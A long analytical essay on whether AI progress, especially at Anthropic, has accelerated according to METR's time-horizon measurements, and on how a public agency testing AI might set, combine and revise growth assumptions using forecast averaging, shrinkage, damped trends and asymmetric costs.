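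On this reading, each company sped up once, and the leading edge of the industry did not speed up twice. nostalgebraist suspects that both speedups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which came later at Anthropic. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough to help much.

METR's claim that AI now explains most of the acceleration is compatible with this account, because a catch-up might have started the acceleration in late 2025 and help from AI might have kept the pace high since. Cotra understands METR's conclusion in roughly this way, but Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. The fast pace has lasted a year, but that doesn't show that AI is sustaining it, because OpenAI's faster trend also continued at a fairly constant rate after 2024. A pace that kept rising would be stronger evidence. *Die Entwicklung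 der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, mentions signs that some growth rates have recently increased further, but gives no figures.

The catch-up account is incomplete too, because it doesn't explain why the faster trend began only in the autumn even though Anthropic had offered a reasoning model since February 2025. Anthropic may have needed that long to expand reinforcement learning, but the public data can't confirm this.

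Epoch AI's analysis of the 2024 break also suggests that a planner can assume both a jump and a steeper slope. On three measures of capability, Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and other models described the data best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. dprkay describes Mythos in the same way, as a jump followed by faster growth. Even with more than a year of later data, Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate, because several other curves also fitted each individual measure well.

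### Whether the index favours checkable tasks

Most benchmark tasks have answers that a program can mark, and developers can also use such tasks for reinforcement learning. A company that shifts its effort towards reinforcement learning may therefore improve its models' benchmark scores faster than their usefulness on other tasks. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility in their model of AI progress.

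METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the AECI's focus on them is one reason the acceleration could be overstated. It partly answers this concern by noting that AECI growth has in some cases understated the growth in real-world effects, according to the translated summary. Outsiders can't judge how common those cases are, and Naam points out that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's about its everyday work.

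The choice of test mattered in 2024 too. Epoch AI's analysis found acceleration on three measures but none on a fourth, which was built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. That exception doesn't cancel the other three results, but anyone who had relied on WeirdML alone would have kept assuming the old rate of progress.

In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson lists other possible explanations for METR's result, including a one-time jump and developers improving the metric rather than the ability it is meant to measure. He adds that he would expect pay and employment for software engineers to rise if AI had made them much more productive, but neither has noticeably risen. Pay and employment figures are better evidence about AI's effects across the economy than about Anthropic's pace, since a few hundred researchers could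 work several times as fast without changing the national figures.

### What Anthropic has said about its own pace

Anthropic's public estimates have mostly been lower than METR's, though they have moved towards it. In February 2026 the company published a risk report on automated AI research. METR (2026) reviewed it in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small and coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

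In August, Anthropic's next public risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. A planner who read only the public report could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3.

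In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported an acceleration of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors, in the filing for its planned stock-market listing, that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra, the threshold requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. But METR's ratio of 1.9 compares the recent pace with the average since March 2024. If Anthropic ever sustained a faster pace than that average, the recent pace is further from the threshold than the ratio suggests.

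Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded on the day METR published. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the cuts make them harder to check. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and where it stands relative to the threshold. That report would help planners most if it included dated scores for every model in the index, so that outsiders could try other baselines and break dates.

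### Whether one company's rate can serve for the industry

The best score from any developer on Epoch AI's public index rose by about 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026, with no clear new break. This and METR's result can both be right, because a company that speeds up raises the best score only after it catches up with the leader. Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year, and that Anthropic was ten points behind in October 2025 and then gained 29 a year. Anthropic would catch up after nearly nine months. A year after the break, the best score would have risen by 19 points instead of 15, and that four-point difference is smaller than the gap between Mythos and Anthropic's old trend.

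This example assumes that a point on one index equals a point on the other, which may not be exactly right. Epoch AI's index also leaves out unreleased models, so it would show an acceleration among them only after a delay. Its steady slope is therefore weak evidence against a speed-up at Anthropic, but good evidence that publicly available models had not begun to improve twice as fast by September.

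For the agency with a three-year testing budget, the difference would matter within a year. If time horizons double every four months, the industry's existing pace, the agency's hardest tasks need to grow from 16 hours to 128 in that time. At 1.4 times that pace they need to reach about 290 hours, and at 1.9 times about 830, or five months of full-time work. The agency tests models from several developers, so it has little reason to make Anthropic's rate its central assumption. But preparing for that rate makes sense, because other companies also use AI in their research, and if Anthropic now leads, its pace becomes the pace of the best models.

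Data from other developers would help show whether the acceleration has spread. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word in a text, and called on others to do the same. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity covers only initial training, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't depend on which benchmarks a company chooses.

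The public index is a more direct test. If Anthropic took the lead in October 2026 and kept gaining 29 points a year, the best score would be about seven points above its previous trend by April 2027, ignoring release delays. A gap that large across models from different families would justify assuming faster progress for the whole industry. If the best score is still close to the previous trend by autumn, catching up would better explain most of what METR measured.

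## Whether the measured trend describes the work a plan depends on

A growth rate can be correct and still not describe the work a plan depends on. The public agency with a three-year testing budget writes tests much like METR's, so METR's trend suits planning that budget fairly well. But if the agency also wants AI agents to take over some of its staff's work, such as checking new test tasks for errors, it needs to know how often agents would succeed, how long a person would take to check the result, and whether the staff would use the agents at all. Any of these could improve at a different rate from a benchmark score.

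### Success half the time

METR's best-known chart gives the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that this is a low bar for a technology whose main problem is unreliability, and that there are no data for 95% or 99% success. Horizons are much shorter even at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%.

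A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through those two values, gives 95% success on tasks of about two minutes and 99% on tasks of about seven seconds. These lengths are probably underestimates and unsuitable for planning, because METR later found that its method had made such curves slope too gently. Still, a company that wants to send an agent's work straight to customers can learn little from the 50% chart.

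Someone who checks every result can use a much less reliable agent. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, an agent completes it with probability p, and checking takes c hours. If a person redoes every failed task, delegating takes c + (1 − p) · T hours on average, which saves time whenever

p > c / T

If a task takes a person four hours and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, an agent that succeeds half the time cuts the person's average time to two and a half hours, assuming the person redoes the failed tasks. If checking takes two hours, the same agent saves no time. Both calculations also assume that checks catch every failure. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

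When an AI has a 50% success rate across a group of tasks, it usually succeeds every time at some and fails every time at others. Nguyen and Fithian found that when the same AI repeated the same task, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs had been independent, with the success rates on the fitted curve, this would have happened in only about 60% of cases. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the average success rate suggests, but an organisation can learn which tasks to delegate.

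### Everyday work inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks their own researchers delegate. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these data to estimate that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He also estimates these task lengths from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a rule of thumb that they double with every five-point gain. The index-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

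The 16 minutes include an adjustment in the agents' favour. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault, because researchers sometimes delegate ambiguous or impossible tasks and agents' tools can break. The adjustment works against his argument by narrowing the gap, and he says his conclusions hardly depend on it.

Both figures in the comparison are rough. The early version of Claude Mythos that METR tested had an 80% horizon of just over three hours, so the nine-hour estimate depends on extrapolating the relation between index and horizon. Using three hours instead, the gap at OpenAI would be twelvefold. Newer models are probably better than Mythos was in spring, but the index gives only an indirect estimate of how much longer their horizons are.

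OpenAI's September 2026 report used estimates of how long a person would need for each task, rather than timing people doing the work. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the report left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If the time estimates were half the true lengths, correcting them would double OpenAI's horizon and halve the gap.

The human times may also reflect different levels of expertise. METR times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, and Naam mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own specialists, that difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

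The type of task probably explains part of the rest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can grade every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few have penalties for mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee adds that at work, goals may change during a project and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well.

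Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong if performance at work improves at the same pace as performance on the benchmark, even if it starts from a much lower level.

### A delay or a slower trend

With a constant gap, performance at work follows the benchmark after a fixed delay. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* relies on this reasoning when it argues that its forecast survives even if all its measurements are off by a factor of ten. The delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings in the gap:

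delay = d · log₂(gap)

| Gap | Delay if horizons double every 4 months | Delay if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, METR's example | 13 months | 23 months |
| 33-fold, Naam's figure for OpenAI | 20 months | 35 months |
| 41-fold, Naam's figure for Google | 21 months | 38 months |
| 100-fold | 27 months | 47 months |

A planner could then push every date back by the delay and keep the same doubling time. Naam accepts this arithmetic and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. His stronger claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Google has published figures for only one period, so its data can't show whether he is right.

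Progress on longer tasks doesn't look slow in OpenAI's results. Between March and October, success rates rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents therefore succeeded more often on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. At success rates of around 23 to 35%, the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in seven months.

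The results change at higher success rates. The table comes from drawing a METR-style curve through the two success rates for each month. The task groups are placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale.

| Success rate | Task length in March | Task length in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | just under 4 months |
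| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's agents improved almost as fast as the industry's benchmark trend when measured at 50% success, but hardly improved at 80%. The same data can therefore fit both Naam's claim and a fast trend. But the last row depends on extending the curve far beyond the published rates. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under eight months, while the 50% figure would barely change.

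An agency that wants agents to do four-hour checking jobs with 80% success would have to wait 16 months if the horizon, starting from 16 minutes, doubled every four months, but six years if it doubled every 19 months.

Changes in which tasks researchers delegate to agents make the trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that such changes may explain part of the rise in success. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A team that split its requests evenly between the two would see 52% succeed. If it moved a tenth of its total requests from coding to monitoring, the rate would rise to 57% even if the model had not improved.

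A change in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. Suppose agents' success rises from 40% to 70% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones, while difficult tasks grow from half of all requests to 80%. The overall success rate then rises from 25% to 38%, but it would have reached 50% if the mix had stayed the same. If this happened at OpenAI, Naam's gap would appear to widen more than it did.

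A fixed set of tasks may not resemble the work a plan depends on. METR's November 2026 tasks are meant to be more realistic. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker on the ones that require judgement, so a planner shouldn't apply the same delay to every kind of task.

### Whether hours measure difficulty

Converting benchmark hours into hours at work makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts AI difficulty well across METR's software tasks, except between two and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. But they also cite METR's finding of little relation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

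Where task length only weakly predicts success, a small gain in ability can greatly lengthen an AI's measured time horizon. Suppose success falls by only two percentage points each time the length of a task doubles. An AI that improves from 50% to 56% on one-hour tasks would then see its 50% time horizon rise from one hour to eight, although its success rate at any given task length would be only about six points higher.

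Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI's ability on a scale that doesn't use hours. After rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons, and were closer to them than the study's own improved estimates in hours were. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks well even where the hours on its axis are misleading. This supports using the trend to compare models more than it supports using it to predict when AI will take over jobs of a given length.

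The problem could grow as horizons pass 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks in the data that Nguyen and Fithian used. They see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relation between time and difficulty will continue for longer tasks. If month-long tasks are barely harder for AI than week-long ones, horizons could jump from a week to a month. If longer tasks are much harder, the trend could stall even while models improve. Both risks apply to the agency's projections for tasks of several hundred hours.

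For someone planning everyday use, the kind of work may matter more than its length. In OpenAI's October data, success was 11 percentage points lower on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour tasks. Success ranged from 79% to 25% across kinds of work. Between August and October, it was 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar. These categories include tasks of different lengths, so the comparison is rough. But a company that wants to automate one kind of work would do better to test agents on that work than to rely on an average time horizon.

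### From finished tasks to output

OpenAI's figures also let us compare the amount of work agents do with how fast its models improve. Both comparisons in the table come mainly from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news article on the company's November report.

| What changed at OpenAI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workdays per researcher per day | 0.5 (May 2026) | 5.7 (October 2026) |
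| Rise in capability index per year | 14 points (Epoch AI's industry rate since late 2024) | 16.4 points (OpenAI's internal version since August 2025) |

Agents worked 11 times as much in October as in May, but the models' capability was rising only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure for the industry. These figures cover different periods, and some of the recent work will affect only later models, so the table can't establish how much agents contribute. Still, planners have good reason not to treat growth in AI use as growth in output.

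OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than measures of activity. As agents take over the easier steps, researchers spend more of their time on the steps that are hardest to automate, and those increasingly limit the pace. If agents did half of a project ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the project would still take 55% of the original time.

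People still supplied most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers working on initial training for GPT-6 Astra said that people came up with every central idea and that models helped carry out those ideas. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, Infobae reports that some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for that model, finds no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although some parts are becoming automated.

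Yet agents that reliably finish only short tasks can still be very useful. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's staff and 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, a gain of about two thirds per person. These answers may be unreliable, because the questions were hypothetical and the developers in METR's 2025 trial had badly misjudged how much AI helped them. Still, a planner who looked only at the 16-minute horizon would not expect researchers to value agents so highly.

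In other companies, managers also have to decide whether to trust the agents. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* predicts that a new autonomy record won't by itself persuade American businesses to hand over control. But AI companies' revenue in 2025 far exceeded the forecasts, so adoption doesn't always disappoint. Someone planning for revenue should therefore start from revenue data, which already reflect customers' willingness to pay.

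### Tasks AI cannot do yet

Judging AI by current tasks can also lead a planner to expect too little. In the Epoch AI essay *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that trends are often the better guide to progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent. But he expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do, for which there is no useful trend. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention programming, mathematics, image generation or question answering, which had become some of AI's most important abilities by 2025.

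Erdil applies this criticism to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, AI affects 20% of tasks, automation is worth the cost in 23% of those, and productivity on them rises by 17.6%. Multiplying the three gives 0.8%. All three inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s. If later systems could affect 60% of tasks and automation were worth the cost in half of them, the same formula would give 5.3%, even if the productivity gain per task stayed at 17.6%.

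For abilities without a trend, Erdil reasons from the human brain. By his estimate, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. Developers already use more than that to train a model, but they lack a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find one, and developers may have used up to 10³⁰ so far. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall at any power of ten between the two. If the total computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers, which gives a 20% chance of finding such a method. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is probably higher because developers don't have to search as evolution did.

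The even spread across 15 powers of ten is a guess, and a different guess would change the answer completely, so the resulting 10% or 20% is too unreliable to base a budget on. The argument has stronger support from history. In 2016 nobody could have extended a benchmark trend for programming by language models, because there was hardly anything to measure. This gives the agency a reason to spend part of its three-year budget on tests that every current system fails, since its other tests could miss an entirely new ability.

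## How an assumption can be set, combined and revised

The agency still has to decide how long its hardest test tasks should be, and the anchors imply very different lengths. METR's original trend, a doubling roughly every 207 days, implies that the hardest tasks would need to grow from 16 hours of human work today to about 184 hours in two years, or 11.5 times as long. The trend METR measured from 2024 on, a doubling every 89 days, implies about 4,700 hours, or 295 times as long. The agency can also average the two trends, move a noisy estimate part of the way towards a steadier one, or let the growth rate fade over time.

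### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the idea of averaging forecasts to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was remarkably close to the truth. In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out how much weight each of two forecasts should get. If neither is biased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight for the first is

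w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When the errors are unrelated, each forecast's weight is proportional to its precision, which is one divided by the variance of its error. If the second forecast's typical error is 50% larger than the first's, the first should get 69% of the weight. If the better forecast alone has an expected squared error of 1, the weighted combination has 0.69 and a plain average has 0.81, so ignoring the difference in quality adds fairly little error.

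Nobody knows the ideal weights, though, so forecasters have to estimate them from past errors. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) gives Smith and Wallis's explanation of why estimated weights often do worse than a plain average. The error in estimating the weights can exceed the benefit of using them, especially if the ideal weights are nearly equal, but even when they are quite unequal. In the example, if errors follow a bell curve, a forecaster who estimates the weights from three past results would have an expected squared error of about 0.88, which is worse than that of the plain average. The forecaster would need five or six past results for estimated weights to do better. Few AI forecasts have that many comparable results behind them.

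Forecasting competitions support simple averages too. In the first M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon ran on 1,001 series, a simple average beat the individual methods. In the later M4 competition, with 100,000 series, an equal-weight average came third on yearly data. The method that came second overall used unequal weights, but it learned them from the whole collection of series, and no such collection exists for AI.

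Wang and colleagues add that averaging forecasts helps when the pace may have changed, because some forecasts adapt to a change faster than others. This applies to the agency's two anchors, because the trend since 2019 will be badly wrong if the faster pace lasts, and the trend since 2024 will be if it doesn't.

### Averaging rates or averaging outcomes

If the agency gives each anchor half the weight, the result still depends on what it averages. The slow trend produces 1.76 doublings a year and the fast one 4.10. Averaging these rates gives 2.93 doublings a year, a doubling time of about 124 days, which makes the tasks 58 times as long in two years. Averaging the two-year growth factors, 11.5 and 295, gives 153. Averaging the doubling times gives 148 days and a factor of only 31, because the slower trend has the longer doubling time and so has more effect on the average.

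The first two answers differ because growth compounds. The average rate gives a number of doublings halfway between those of the two trends, so its outcome is five times the slow one and a fifth of the fast one. In hours, that is much closer to the slow outcome, so it is lower than the average of the two outcomes.

Averaging rates suits a decision in which being wrong by a given factor is about equally bad in either direction, as can be true when choosing the difficulty of a test. Averaging outcomes is better for estimating an expected bill. At $50 an hour, with four people attempting each of thirty tasks, every hour of task length costs the agency $6,000. If it had to pay for whatever tests turned out to be necessary, the bill would be $1.1 million on the slow trend and $28 million on the fast one, or nearly $15 million on average. A budget based on the blended rate of 124 days would be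 only $5.6 million. A finance ministry can't assume that savings in one such programme will offset overruns in another, since they all depend on the same AI progress.

The average outcome becomes less useful over longer periods. After four years, the average rate gives growth of about 3,400 times, while the average outcome is about 43,000 times. The average outcome is almost exactly half the fast outcome, so it mainly reflects how much weight the planner gave the fastest rate.

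Adding more anchors helps only if they contain new information. The LEAP experts' forecast for 2026 nearly repeats METR's original trend. If the agency added it as a third anchor with equal weight, growth at the average rate would fall from 58-fold to 33-fold.

### Letting the amount of data set the weight

Equal weights ignore how much data lies behind the recent rate. Shrinkage takes this into account by moving a noisy estimate towards a steadier one, and moving it further the noisier it is. If the old rate is the steadier estimate and k years have passed since a possible change of pace, the recent rate should get a weight of

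τ² / (τ² + s²/k)

Here s is the yearly noise and τ is how much a new pace typically differs from the old one. If the two are equal, as they roughly were for American productivity, the weight on the recent rate is k/(k + 1), which is half after one year, two thirds after two and four fifths after four.

METR calculated the 89-day doubling time from about two years of data. Giving it a weight of two thirds produces a doubling time of 110 days and 100-fold growth in two years. If the recent years are twice as noisy as the formula assumes, the weight falls to one third and the growth to 34-fold. This is a real possibility because METR's newest estimates are its least certain. Nobody knows the right value of τ for AI either.

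The difference between 58 and 100 is only 0.8 doublings, while the two anchors are 4.7 doublings apart. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds more generally that weights have to differ by a surprisingly large amount before two combinations of the same forecasts differ meaningfully. The agency would therefore gain little from arguing over whether the weight should be a half or two thirds.

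### Letting a trend fade

Both of these methods produce a constant rate, which is hard to defend over ten years. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a damped trend, in which each period's growth is a fixed fraction φ of the growth in the period before. Total growth over h periods is

trend × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

With a factor of 0.9 a year, growth is 90% of trend in the first year, 81% in the second, and so on. Ten years then add up to 5.9 years of trend growth, and the total never exceeds nine years, however far ahead the planner looks.

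| Factor per year | Trend growth over 2 years | Over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.4 years' worth | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 1 (no damping) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 1.1 (accelerating) | 2.3 | 6.7 | 17.5 |

For AI, a planner would apply the factor to the number of doublings per year. At the blended rate, a factor of 0.9 lowers two-year growth from 58-fold to 32-fold. Over ten years it leaves 17 doublings instead of 29, which would still turn a 16-hour task into one of about 1,200 years of full-time work. Task length is no longer a sensible measure that far ahead, with or without damping.

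The evidence for damping trends is good on average but weaker for series like AI's. Gardner and McKenzie tested damping on the 1,001 series from the first M-competition. It made little difference one or two periods ahead, but 18 months ahead it cut the average error from 24.8% to 21.7%. Most of the yearly series in a smaller sample had strong trends. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of them, and accuracy hardly changed. Forecasts from another method, which damped every series, fell well below the data at long horizons when the trend was strong.

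Later results were more favourable. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2011) fitted the method to 3,003 series from the M3 competition. The fitted trend was damped in 57% or 71% of the yearly series, depending on how they set the starting values. But the yearly forecasts in both competitions ran only six years ahead, so they can't show whether damping works over a decade.

The 2011 paper also explains that the factor can represent the chance that a trend lasts another period. A factor of 0.9 then implies a 10% chance each year that growth stops, and a 35% chance that the trend survives the whole decade. The 5.9 years are the average time the trend lasts within that decade. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development would not accept that the trend can only weaken. The case for damping is therefore weak for the agency's two-year decision.

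### When mistakes cost different amounts

The agency would rather have tests that are too hard than too easy, so its central forecast isn't the best number to plan on. Suppose each doubling by which the tests fall short is four times as bad as each doubling by which they overshoot.

Let F be the chance that growth turns out lower than planned. Planning for slightly more growth wastes one unit of cost in that case and saves four units otherwise. It is worth doing as long as 4 · (1 − F) is greater than F, and the two are equal when F is 80%. The agency should therefore plan on the 80th percentile, a level that growth has only a one-in-five chance of exceeding. In general, the right percentile is

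cost of underpreparing / (cost of underpreparing + cost of overpreparing)

The agency needs a range to turn a percentile into hours. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that growth will fall between the slow and fast outcomes, and assumes that the number of doublings follows a bell curve.

| Cost of too little preparation compared with too much | Percentile to plan on | Growth in two years | Length of hardest tasks |
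|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 20th | 20 times | 320 hours |
| Equal | 50th | 58 times | 930 hours |
| Four times | 80th | 169 times | 2,700 hours |
| Nine times | 90th | 295 times | 4,700 hours |

A task of 2,700 hours is about 16 months of full-time work. The agency could hardly time people doing it within a two-year plan, so it would need another way to judge how hard the task is.

The agency still forecasts 58-fold growth and should record that figure separately from the 169-fold growth it plans for. Otherwise a ministry might mistake 169 for the agency's central estimate and add its own safety margin. Two margins of this size would put the plan at about the 95th percentile, which is right only if underpreparing is about twenty times as bad as overpreparing. Recording both figures also lets the agency check the forecast later, since growth should exceed the forecast about half the time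 but the planning number only a fifth of the time.

The cost ratio is open to dispute. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government that prepares too early still gains useful staff and testing capacity, while dangerous AI without safeguards could do severe harm. But they also warn that the losses from excessive caution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations never pursued. Without an estimate of the ratio, the argument for preparing early can justify almost any amount of spending. For security policies, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, which supports using a high percentile for the agency's tests. For policies on jobs and training, they think governments can mostly respond to effects they observe, provided they build the necessary programmes in advance.

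### Matching the anchor to the horizon

As with Hilton's rule for choosing a window, the best starting point depends on how far ahead a plan looks.

| Horizon | Where to start | What to adjust for |
|---|---|---|
| One or two years | The trend of the last two or three years | Few recent data: move part of the way towards the longer trend |
| Three to five years | An average of the recent and longer trends | Limits on money, chips and electricity |
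| Ten years or more | Separate scenarios; for national output, the long-run average | A fading trend, and the possibility of much faster growth |

Limits on inputs start to matter in the middle row. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), reports estimates that the computing power used in training can keep growing at its recent pace until about 2030, when electricity may begin to limit it. The largest training run might then draw about six gigawatts, compared with an average of 477 gigawatts for the United States. The computing power used to train models to reason had been growing tenfold a year, and Hobbs and colleagues expected that to slow to about fourfold in 2026. A planner looking five years ahead should therefore check whether developers have found a substitute for this growth before assuming that the pace of progress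 since 2024 will continue.

### When separate scenarios work better

Combining forecasts can produce a rate of progress that none of them predicts. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, gives an example in which one method predicts three to four years between major breakthroughs and another predicts 18 months to two years. A combined forecast might be two to three years, with a wider margin of error. The wider margin is sensible, but the central estimate falls between the two predicted ranges.

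Planning for a single middle figure does little harm when a planner can do more or less of the same thing, such as hiring extra staff. Scenarios are better when different outcomes require different actions. The agency can still time people on tasks of 184 hours, but not on tasks of 4,700 hours, so preparing for 930 hours could leave it with the wrong kind of test in either case. It could instead pay for the shorter tasks now and begin designing tests that don't need human timing. After a year, the two trends imply tasks of about 54 and 275 hours, far enough apart to help the agency decide where to spend the rest of its money.

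Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030. If progress stalls, AI still handles tasks that take people hours. If progress slows, AI handles clearly defined tasks that take hours or days. If it continues, AI handles many professional tasks that take a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at most or all kinds of work that need thought. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence can't rule out any of the four.

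These labels need checking against current data before anyone plans with them. METR measured a time horizon of three hours at 80% success in spring 2026. From there, month-long tasks would arrive in summer 2029 at the old rate of doubling every 207 days, or in spring 2028 at the blended rate. The scenario in which progress "continues" is therefore closer to the old trend than to the recent one. The paper also uses information only up to October 2025. Time horizons have risen a great deal since then, so a stall now would leave AI at a higher level than the paper describes.

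The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Kerema and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, also allows for a range of outcomes. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a summary under the same title, which lists both continued progress and a slowdown or plateau by 2030 as possible. The two publications aren't independent evidence for this range, because the report's writing team helped Hobbs and colleagues with the summary.

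Scenarios can also cover more than the speed of AI progress. For its first set, the UK Government Office for Science chose five major uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. Researchers removed the implausible ones, and experts picked five of the remaining 13. Its updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has two scenarios in which AI progress slows. There is little disruption in one, but widely available models still displace many workers in the other. A department that planned only around the speed of progress would miss that difference.

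The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and they leave out new British policies so that departments can test their own plans in each scenario. The agency can use them to see that a plan fails in one future, but to decide whether to spend $5 million or $15 million on tests, it has to judge for itself how likely each future is. Sarma and colleagues suggest starting with investments that are useful in every scenario, such as technical staff and the capacity to evaluate AI systems.

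### A sample assumption

For the first two years of its budget, the agency might assume the equally weighted average of the two rates, which is close to the 131-day doubling time METR measured for the period since 2023.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Length of the hardest test tasks at the end of 2028, starting from 16 hours at the end of 2026 |
| Measure | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that the best publicly available model completes half the time |
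| Cross-check | Best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, rising by about 15 points a year |
| Forecast | Doubling every 124 days; growth of 58 times, with an 80% range of 12 to 295 times |
| Number to plan on | 169 times, because underpreparing costs four times as much as overpreparing |
| Review date | End of June 2027, then every six months |
| Trigger for a faster rate | Growth of more than 5.3 times in six months, at two reviews in a row |
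| Trigger for a slower rate | Growth of less than 1.4 times in six months, at two reviews in a row |
| Trigger for an early review | A model solves nearly all the hardest tasks, or major developers sharply cut spending on computing power |

The agency leaves the third year open until the review at the end of 2027. Reviewing every six months fits the advice of Sarma and colleagues, who think yearly assessments would be too slow if AI develops as fast as some forecasters expect.

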